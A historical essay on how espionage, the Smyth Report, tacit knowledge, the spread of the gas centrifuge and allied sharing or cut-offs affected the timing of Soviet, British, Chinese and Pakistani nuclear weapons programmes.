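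Smyth and some of his colleagues favored publishing the report because they thought citizens needed the facts to judge nuclear policy. General Groves, who commissioned it, expected the broad outline to come out anyway, since tens of thousands of people were about to leave the Manhattan Project and journalists were eager to talk to them. He therefore preferred to publish a version he could edit. People could then discuss anything in the report freely but risked prosecution if they revealed more.

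The editors' written criteria allowed them to release anything that a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a year or less in a well-equipped college laboratory. In effect, they were estimating how soon others would discover each secret without the report, and they judged that a secret was hardly worth keeping if that would take less than a year. Groves also wanted to leave out the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, arguing that an average scientist could hardly do this work without materials that were unavailable outside the project. The report did not mention implosion.

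James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, was alarmed when he read the draft of the Smyth Report, but Groves and his advisers persuaded him to accept it. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new US Atomic Energy Commission, called its publication "a serious breach of security". The Soviets had typeset a translation by mid-November 1945 and printed some 30,000 copies in early 1946.

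Accounts differ on how much the translation helped. Ord writes that it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew most of its contents, and mainly confirmed what the spies had sent. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), values it more highly, as a guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems and a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the programme. Both can be right, because they have different readers in mind. Kurchatov learned little from it, but he could not show the stolen papers to most of his staff. The Smyth Report was public, so engineers could read it without learning that the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos.

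Groves had tried to protect the technical details, while his critics worried more about the outline. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong" in the circumstances of the late 1940s. Scientists who know which methods worked can avoid spending years on failed ones. The Soviets were unusual in having both the outline from Groves and many of the missing details from spies.

The editors also revealed a reactor problem by trying to remove mention of it. As a reactor runs, some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, an effect called poisoning. The first edition of the Smyth Report, about a thousand copies produced by the army, stated that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation" of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Groves had the sentence deleted from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

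The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. Ord, following Rhodes, says the discrepancy alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. This is likely, since anyone comparing the two editions would wonder why one lacked the sentence. But the translation does not show how much time the hint saved. The British edition of 1945 also kept the sentence, so deleting it from the American one could not have hidden it for long.

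### Uranium sets the pace

Neither the spies nor the Smyth Report could give Kurchatov the roughly 50 tons of pure uranium he needed for his first reactor. In November 1942 the government had ordered work to begin at a mine in Tajikistan, with a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, supplying the reactor would have taken more than twelve years. Shamberg reports that the Central Asian mines had only 565 workers in April 1945, and that donkeys and occasionally camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains.

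Soviet scientists made up for the shortage of uranium with oxide they found in Germany in 1945, and a plant near Moscow had turned it into metal by November 1946. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year, which is as much as the lower estimates for all the spying. The Americans had tried to prevent such a find by removing a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control, and Groves had bombers attack a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. But in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, which eased the shortage.

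Gordin argues that stolen design information weakened this attempt to control ore. The poor ore available to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium, while extracting enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium probably helped the Soviets less by easing the ore shortage than by sparing them the wait for a huge separation industry, although they started building one anyway. Purified uranium is the same whether it comes from poor or rich ore, and the plutonium route may even have needed more of it. Ord estimates that the American uranium bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the American plutonium programme about 500 tonnes for several bombs. Using plutonium also made the Soviets depend on implosion, which was the hardest part of the design and the part the spies could help with most.

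Because the factories and the design team worked in parallel, the date of the first bomb depended on whichever finished last:

date of the bomb = the later of the date when enough plutonium is ready and the date when a working design is ready

A stolen design therefore saves no more time once plutonium is the constraint. The Soviet Union had very little plutonium in 1949. Its first bomb used 6.5 kilograms, and Khariton suggested that the country then had no bombs until its second test, in 1951. Even perfect American blueprints could hardly have brought the first test forward by much.

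The shortage of uranium also weakens Rhodes's estimate of two years, because Kurchatov knew about plutonium from 1943 but could not fill a reactor until after the war. Meanwhile, he trained a team, set technical standards for uranium metal and built a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), which produced his first micrograms of plutonium. This preparation was useful but unlikely to have been worth two full years.

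### How much time the spies saved

The American lead was 49 months, from the test in New Mexico in July 1945 to the Soviet test in August 1949, which came earlier than most American officials had expected. Holloway's judgement is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If that means two or three years after August 1949, the sum is:

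49 + 24 = 73 months

49 + 36 = 85 months

Spying thus removed between a third and two-fifths of the lead the United States would otherwise have had. This range is rough because "1951 or 1952" could mean any date from January 1951 to December 1952, so the lead without spying could have been anywhere from about 66 to 89 months.

| Estimate | Time saved by spying | American lead without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
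| Gordin | possibly none | possibly 49 months |
| Ord, on the usual range | 1 to 2 years | 61 to 73 months |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | at least 18 months | at least 67 months |
| Rhodes | 2 years | 73 months |
| Khariton, in Higgins | 2 to 3 years | 73 to 85 months |
| Holloway | 2 to 3 years | 73 to 85 months |

Khariton told Higgins that intelligence had brought the test forward by "two or three years". His estimate is somewhat credible because it went against his interests. He was angry at former KGB officers who claimed credit for the bomb, and in *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the idea that spies, and not physicists, were responsible for it. But he had also supported the decision to copy the American design, so he had a reason to think that copying had helped. Holloway's matching figure may not be independent confirmation, since Holloway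 interviewed Khariton for his research.

Holloway bases his estimate on the strength of Soviet physics before the war. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, close to the MAUD committee's figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). The German invasion kept them from publishing the result. They had relied on a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who later recalled wondering whether to publish it. So the Soviet Union had a good answer to one of the central questions before any spy supplied one, partly because Peierls had published in an open journal.

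Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. He suggests that Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that they may have used up whatever time it could have saved. But he grants that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". Reducing uncertainty helps even if the expected date stays the same, because a team with an unproven design may fail its first test and lose a year finding out why.

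His argument is stronger for the details of the bomb than for the choice of which approach to pursue. If Khariton's group had to redo every calculation for the implosion design, having the sketches may not have shortened the work by much. But confirming that a reactor could run on natural uranium took very little checking, and the alternative was to carry on with a layout that could not work. The historian Mark Kramer similarly says in The Moscow Times that espionage helped Soviet scientists by steering them away from false leads. A saving of one to two years seems most plausible. Three years is possible if the team would have struggled with implosion on its own, but the shortage of uranium makes anything longer hard to believe.

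By helping the Soviet Union test a bomb sooner, the leaks may also have made Stalin more willing to risk a war. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, and the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, writing with the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev, attribute this partly to his belief that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. Stalin also had other reasons for changing his mind, including the communist victory in China in 1949.

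### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also told the Soviets about early American work on a hydrogen bomb, but this time the design was wrong. Edward Teller and his colleagues at Los Alamos had proposed using an atomic bomb to ignite one end of a long column of heavy hydrogen, hoping the fusion reaction would spread along it. American calculations in 1950 showed that the reaction would probably die out. The Americans did not find a working design until 1951, after Fuchs had gone to prison.

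Khariton told Higgins that the spies who sent this material "did not realise it was all wrong", and that Soviet scientists developed the hydrogen bomb entirely on their own. Holloway also credits them with developing it independently. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, argued in a 1952 memorandum that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information would have run into the same failure as the American one.

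German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who later wrote the programme's history, found that a report from Fuchs in 1948 prompted the leadership to expand work on the hydrogen bomb. The expansion brought in Andrei Sakharov, who soon proposed a different design of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Zeldovich's group kept working on a version of Teller's idea until about 1954, then gave up. The leak therefore led some very good physicists to work for years on a dead end, but Soviet leaders also learned from it that the Americans were interested, which helped start the work that succeeded.

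Soviet scientists had no quick way to discover the mistake. The explosions of 1945 had shown them that the stolen atomic bomb design worked. But nobody had tested Teller's early hydrogen bomb design, so they had to work out for themselves that it would fail.

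## Why documents are often not enough, and why rivals rediscover

Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 and still needed four years to explode a copy. They spent part of that time waiting for plutonium. They may have spent another part learning things the description left out, because people who build complicated devices know more than they write down. If documents are not enough, a leak helps a rival less than the leader fears. A rival's engineers may also be able to work out the method without the documents, in which case secrecy protects the lead less than the leader expects.

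### Knowledge that stays with people

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge matters in bomb design comes from two Edinburgh sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They were interested in disarmament, and argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb again would have to reinvent much of the work. The same reasoning applies to a rival that has a leader's documents but not its designers.

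Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. According to the article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Robert Oppenheimer thought in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Edward Teller recalled that his friend, the physicist Eugene Wigner, warned him not to join because the design would be easy once the plutonium was available. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb had been in place by April 1943, when new recruits heard it in five lectures. Most of the extra people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. For example, the physicists had expected to buy a suitable gun from the military for the gun-type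 bomb, but ended up designing most of it themselves.

This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but the rest might still have been possible to write down. Some of what Los Alamos learned can be stated in a sentence, such as that plutonium from a reactor contains a troublesome impurity. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the missing knowledge might already have been written down in other fields, such as metallurgy.

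They addressed this more directly by interviewing nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they said the programs were approximations and that it took experience to know which results to trust. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become useful. One man had tried to put everything designers know into a classified textbook and had failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic."

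Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress the experience they gained partly through tests. But colleagues who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that nearly all the designers had worked on compact, highly refined warheads that left little room for error. A country building its first bomb can make it larger and more tolerant of error, so it may need much less of this kind of judgement.

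### Programmes that had the documents

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952. Staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a bomb. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, and the first was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. However, Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so its failures do not show that it would have struggled to copy a Los Alamos bomb.

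Pakistan is a better case, though the evidence is secondhand. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed bomb design, reportedly one that China had successfully tested in 1966. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. One official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first try. China had received little help with its own design. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers on implosion, which the Chinese managed to read. China tested its first bomb four years later.

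Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is an imperfect test of whether a country can make up for a lack of skill by buying equipment and collecting documents. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, gathered the open literature and obtained computer programs. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had at least five bomb designs, but it had finished none of them and had too few skilled people. Its slow progress cannot all be blamed on a lack of skill, because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which probably forced it to switch from plutonium to the more demanding work of enriching uranium.

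Other evidence counts against the argument. The five countries that followed the United States in testing a bomb before 1995 all seem to have succeeded on their first attempt, which is surprising if the judgement needed is hard to acquire. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was far weaker than expected. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the Americans had. And every programme except Livermore's had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so we can't tell from a programme's length how long the design took.

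The main objection is that trained people can rebuild a skill given enough time. Every successful programme did so, usually without help from anyone who had already built a bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states found their workers, if not among unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that people can also learn to handle nuclear materials by working with civilian reactors, and to shape explosions by working on conventional weapons. James Tuck, who suggested the shaped explosives for the American implosion bomb, had previously worked on armour-piercing weapons in Britain.

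The two sociologists accept much of this objection. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down but doesn't necessarily stop them. They also accept that a crude bomb might take much less skill. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent. Their evidence supports the view that a country with a design but no experience would be delayed by several years, but not that it would never be able to build a bomb.

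### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American government tested how far a country could get toward a nuclear bomb without secret documents. France had become the fourth country to explode one in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about the next, which they called the "Nth country". In spring 1964 Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a bomb using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The bomb had to be powerful enough to significantly affect a small country's foreign relations.

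The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not reveal that they were on the right track. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" told them they could afford only one kind of bomb material. They thought they could have finished a uranium gun-type bomb much sooner, but they chose plutonium and implosion because they considered implosion more efficient, better suited to later development and more interesting to work on. Two reviewers at Livermore remarked that a real government might care less about interesting physics and more about quick results.

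The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their final report in December 1966, after three person-years of work by their count. The design underwent a hypothetical test in April 1967, but Dobson and Selden spent months briefing officials before they learned the result. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

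Three person-years is a tiny effort compared with wartime Los Alamos. The young physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, including much of what had been new in 1943. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. Many countries could find three such people. More troubling, the physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report listed possible security leaks there and in the published literature. The censored version does not show whether any of these leaks helped them.

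The experiment ended with a paper design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. But nobody had to cast the explosives, shape the plutonium or find out why a component kept cracking, and Los Alamos and its successors had found this practical work especially difficult. A real country would also have needed plutonium. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. The physicists thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

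In the mid-1960s, stealing a basic bomb design would have saved a country a few person-years of physics in a project that employed hundreds of people. It might not have shortened the project at all, since the physicists could have worked on the design while others built the reactor. The theft would have been worth more if the stolen papers also described how to make the parts. But Frank told officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than the basic facts in a set of blueprints.

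### How the gas centrifuge spread

Instead of making plutonium, such a country could enrich uranium with a gas centrifuge, which spins the uranium as a gas at very high speed so that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and the uranium-235 stays closer to the middle. The American bomb programme favoured this method early on. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method that later did most of the enrichment. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, led all the centrifuge research there. He could not make the machines reliable, and the programme dropped them in 1944.

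*Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), drawing on research by the nuclear engineer and centrifuge historian R. Scott Kemp, describes how captured scientists in the Soviet Union solved the mechanical problems that Beams could not solve. Working in the early 1950s, the scientists, who included the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, changed how the spinning part was supported, steadied and driven. Their machine needed no special materials, and most of the engineering ideas dated from around 1900. Kemp concludes that the Americans could have built a working centrifuge during the war. Ord blames the wartime failure on teams that settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. The later machines were about fifty times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium.

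The United States had wrongly concluded from its secret wartime work that centrifuges were not worth the effort, so it mostly stopped studying them. The Soviet Union held the better design for several years, until it released Zippe in 1956. American officials brought him to Washington for a briefing early in 1957, according to the National Security Archive. In 1958 and 1959 he worked at the University of Virginia, where he showed Beams's colleagues how to build the machine. His progress reports, with diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified.

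Zippe's visit shows how quickly know-how can travel with a person. The Virginia laboratory had worked on centrifuges since about 1940 without finding his solution, but it had Zippe's machine within about a year of his arrival. His reports then spread the method to people he never met. The head of Iraq's later centrifuge programme said he got a copy of them from an Italian on the original mailing list.

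In 1960 the American government tried to make centrifuge technology secret again. In a report that year, Union Carbide, which ran uranium plants for the government, warned that a small hidden centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The National Security Archive (2012) describes estimates that a country without much industry would need about eight years. But the important advances had come from Europeans working outside the United States, and officials worried that American secrecy would achieve nothing if Dutch and German work stayed open. The West Europeans agreed to keep their centrifuge work secret from 1960, but Zippe's American reports were already circulating.

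### Stealing the centrifuge or developing it

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the new secrecy by working in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. Khan's first-hand knowledge of the machines made him more useful than a spy who had only photographed the drawings. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology later spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

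Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return. It probably had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, so the whole effort took seven to ten years. That is roughly the eight years that American analysts had expected a country without much industry to need on its own. The comparison is rough, because the analysts were guessing and Pakistan had to obtain many parts despite export controls. Khan's theft may well have saved Pakistan a few years, but the work was still slow and may not have been much cheaper. Acton estimates in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that a meaningful enrichment capability costs a few hundred million dollars or more, with or without stolen technology.

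Other countries developed centrifuges without a theft on this scale. Kemp studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He found that technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with what a centrifuge requires. He counted 14 countries that succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Australia's programme began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer and had at most six researchers in its first three years. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

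Kemp's count covers the ability to build centrifuges, and most of the countries never went on to make bombs. Enriching uranium for a weapon also takes a large plant, not just a few good machines in a laboratory. Not all of these countries rediscovered the method independently, since Zippe's reports were available to anyone who could find a copy. But their experience shows that small teams could turn a published description into a working machine, which is hard to reconcile with the argument about tacit knowledge. One likely reason they succeeded is that engineers can build a single centrifuge cheaply, watch it fail and try again the next week. A bomb designer gets very few full tests, and each one uses up scarce material.

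### Why later bomb projects took longer

If technical knowledge were the main obstacle, bomb projects should have become faster as that knowledge spread. They became slower. The approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show the trend:

| Country | Start of programme | First test or weapon | Years taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
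| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | about 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about seventeen if they began later. Most of the later projects failed altogether. Hymans blames management, arguing that the earlier governments generally let scientists run their own work, while many later ones had weak institutions and leaders who interfered, demanded quick results and drove out good people.

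Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that knowing how to run a research programme is still hard, and that their own political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

The Soviet Union is harder to fit into Hymans's explanation. Beria threatened people and the bomb designers feared punishment, yet they finished in four years. But Stalin gave Kurchatov almost anything he asked for, and the country had excellent physicists. The later slowdown may also have other causes. Later teams had to hide their work from inspectors and get around export controls, and some projects came under military attack. Many of the states best able to build a bomb also either had one already or had decided against it, so those still trying had weaker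 industries. Management probably explains part of the difference between seven years and seventeen, but these averages cannot show how much.

### When secrecy about a method gains time

Tacit knowledge can make a lead longer without making secrecy more effective. A rival that reads a method in a journal still has to learn the craft, just as a thief does. The delay that secrecy itself causes is therefore:

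delay from secrecy = (time to rediscover and master the method, or to steal and master it, whichever is shorter) − time to master it from open publication

Suppose a rival would need three years to master a published method, four years to steal and master it, and seven years to discover and master it alone. Secrecy then delays the rival by one year if the rival can steal the method, and by four years if it cannot. The three years of learning protect the leader in either case. Secrecy accounts for part of those three years only if it also stops the leader's experts from teaching the rival, as Zippe taught the Americans and Khan taught Pakistan.

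Secrecy is most likely to delay a rival by years when capable people keep missing the answer and nobody who knows it leaves. The Soviet centrifuge met both conditions until 1956. Secrecy gains only months when the method follows from published physics and the rival has good physicists already looking for it, as when German physicists discovered the plutonium route in 1940. It gains nothing when the method is already available elsewhere, or when the rival needs just as long to get something else, such as plutonium.

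## Sharing with allies and cutting them off

A government that shares a technology can send things a spy would struggle to smuggle out, such as working samples, engineers to explain them and whole factories, but it can also stop sending them. Britain gave the United States two important secrets in 1940 and 1941 and lost access to American ones in 1946. The Soviet Union gave China much of a nuclear industry, then withdrew its help before finishing the work.

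### What Britain gave the United States

In September 1940, with Britain under threat of invasion, a group of scientists led by Sir Henry Tizard took British military secrets to Washington. The most valuable was the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful radio waves only 10 centimetres long. Shorter waves need a smaller antenna, so with this device good radar could fit into aircraft. John Randall and Harry Boot had built it at Birmingham University a few months earlier. An American, Albert Hull, had made a simpler magnetron in 1916, but American laboratories had no device that produced as much power at so short a wavelength.

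The British first demonstrated the magnetron in America at Bell Labs on 6 October, according to Physics Today (1985). When Bell's engineers X-rayed the sample, they found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six. With the drawings alone, they might have built the wrong device, but they also had a working magnetron and the help of Edward Bowen, a British radar physicist who could ask his colleagues at home about the difference.

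Bell produced its first thirty magnetrons that same month and more than a million by the end of the war, according to Military Wiki's *Tizard Mission*. MIT News reports that the visit also led directly to a new radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The partners had radar in aircraft by early 1941, according to Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*.

There is no good estimate of when the Americans would have invented the cavity magnetron themselves. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019) notes that inventors in France, Russia and Japan had made cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, but that nobody had pursued them. Rediscovery was therefore quite possible, but the invention might also have gone unused. The transfer worked so quickly because Britain had a design but too few factories to exploit it, and the United States had the factories.

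Tizard's group also carried British research on a uranium bomb, according to Imperial War Museums, but that research had little effect for another year. The American uranium committee, under the government physicist Lyman Briggs, had little money or sense of urgency. In summer 1941 Britain sent Briggs the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, and heard nothing back. Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed the Birmingham physics department, flew to the United States to find out why. Ord recounts that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant took the results straight to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and both men pressed the case for a bomb in Washington.

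The British findings added urgency and also corrected a mistake. American physicists had been thinking about a bomb that used slow neutrons, as reactors do, but a slow reaction would heat the uranium and blow it apart before much of it had split. According to Ord, the Americans went two years without considering fast neutrons, until the British explained the problem and its solution.

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British conclusions to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt told him to speed up the work. The United States had spent about $15 million on the bomb before it fully committed to the project, and it spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years. The MAUD report did not cause all of this increase, since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Oliphant's own effect is even harder to measure, because Bush had already heard the main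 findings in July from an American who had attended a MAUD meeting. Oliphant may have saved only weeks or a few months. The report as a whole probably saved more, and even six months would have mattered, because a first test in January 1946 instead of July 1945 might have come after the war with Japan had ended.

In Washington, the MAUD report went to an official who did nothing with it, and a visitor who understood the physics had to get it acted on. Nobody there suspected a trick, whereas Beria distrusted Moscow's copy of the findings.

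### Britain on its own

Roosevelt proposed a joint bomb project in October 1941, but the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. The Americans overtook them within a year, and in January 1943 sharply restricted what they would share. Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange that August with the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. About two dozen scientists from the British mission then worked at Los Alamos. They learned a great deal about bomb design but much less about making plutonium, because the Americans kept nearly all of them away from the reactors at Hanford.

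Congress ended the exchange with the McMahon Act of August 1946, which made it illegal to give secret nuclear information to any foreign country, even an ally. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, but they did know that Alan Nunn May had been arrested that spring for leaking secrets to the Soviet Union, and his arrest had strengthened the case for tight control.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee's ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, more than seven months before the Act passed, so the Act did not start the British bomb programme. But American behaviour strengthened the ministers' wish for a bomb of their own. In October 1946, by one participant's later account, ministers were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late and changed their minds. He had just had a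 humiliating talk with his American counterpart and wanted a bomb with a British flag on it. In January 1947, Attlee and a few colleagues formally decided to build one.

Britain might still have settled for less than a complete programme. In 1949 the British and American governments discussed a plan under which the United States would make most of the weapons and Britain would receive a share. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs was arrested in February 1950. The cut-off therefore seems to have had more effect on how independent the British programme became than on whether Britain had one.

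A reasonable guess is that losing American help delayed Britain's first atomic bomb by one or two years. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after formally deciding to build it. William Penney, who led the design, had worked at Los Alamos, and his team could draw on what its members remembered. Plutonium took longer. The first reactor at Windscale started up in October 1950, and the plant produced its first plutonium metal only about six months before the test. American advice on reactors and chemical plants could have shortened that wait, but Britain would still have had to build them during severe shortages. The estimated delay would be longer if the United States would otherwise have given Britain plutonium or finished bombs.

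The hydrogen bomb is a cleaner test, because the Americans found their working design in 1951, when the law barred them from sharing it with the British. The British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Its first attempts, in May and June 1957, were much less powerful than intended, and it succeeded that November. Receiving the American design on the day of the decision would have saved Britain at most three years and four months, and the actual saving would have been smaller because Britain would still have had to make and test the device.

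In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified, signed an agreement that July and soon adopted an American warhead design. The original law was meant to stop the spread of nuclear knowledge, but it had given Britain a reason to build its own bomb, and the amendment then rewarded Britain for doing so.

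### What China received before the Soviet Union left

When Mao Zedong asked Nikita Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev advised him to concentrate on the economy and offered a small research reactor. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) attributes Khrushchev's later generosity to his weak position in Moscow. Mao backed him against his rivals in summer 1957, and that October Khrushchev agreed to help with the bomb itself, promising uranium enrichment equipment, the uranium gas to feed it, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

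Soviet scientists had their own reasons to help China. In April 1954, Igor Kurchatov and the minister for the nuclear industry wrote a letter urging their government to supply China with a reactor (Ichikawa 2019, *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*). They praised several Chinese physicists by name, some of whom had trained in the West, and noted that the equipment could produce no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, China would have needed more than three and a half years to make the 6.5 kilograms used in the first Soviet bomb.

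The Soviet Union limited its help to China even when relations were good. Soviet weapons designers who lectured in China in 1958 could discuss only their own parts of a 1951 bomb, and their leaders refused to share a newer one. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of Chinese weapons research, believed that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead of China.

Relations worsened in August 1958, when China shelled an island held by the Taiwanese government without consulting Moscow. China then delayed handing over an unexploded American missile that the Soviets wanted to study, and when the missile arrived, a crucial sensor was missing. Meanwhile, the model bomb stayed in sealed, guarded railway cars for about half a year because no order to send it had come. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China it was suspending delivery to avoid upsetting talks on a nuclear test ban. By late August 1960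 it had also withdrawn all its nuclear specialists, with only nine of thirty promised industrial projects complete.

Shen and Xia and Ichikawa between them show how uneven the result was:

| Item | State when Soviet aid ended |
| --- | --- |
| Research reactor and cyclotron | Working since 1958 |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Main plant largely complete |
| Reactor for making plutonium | Foundations only |
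| Plant for separating plutonium | Still awaiting a decision |
| Model bomb and blueprints | Never delivered |

Ichikawa suggests this helps explain why China gave priority to a uranium bomb. China's official history stresses how inadequate the aid was, but also reports that the Lanzhou plant was nearly finished.

Estimates of how much time Soviet aid saved China's nuclear program differ widely. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports repeated Soviet claims that the aid saved at least fifteen years, but rejects them and argues that the aid hindered China in the longer run. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid. If it had saved fifteen years or more, China would not have had a bomb on its own until 1979 or later, which is hard to believe of a country that developed a hydrogen bomb by itself in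 the 1960s. It is just as hard to believe that the aid was a hindrance, because China had few nuclear specialists in 1955, and the Soviet Union trained many more and built most of the factory that supplied the first bomb. The aid probably saved several years, though nobody has shown how many.

It is easier to estimate how long the withdrawal delayed China. In their letter of June 1959, the Soviet leaders predicted that China would need at least two more years to produce bomb material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. By that forecast, China was at most about two and a half years late, and the famine and economic collapse of those years probably caused part of the delay. The forecast is a weak guide, since the Soviets wanted to persuade China that it did not need the model yet.

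They may have been right about the model, though. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) reports that Chinese physicists submitted a preliminary theoretical design for the bomb in March 1963, ten months before Lanzhou had the uranium for it. So the missing model probably delayed the test less than the missing equipment did.

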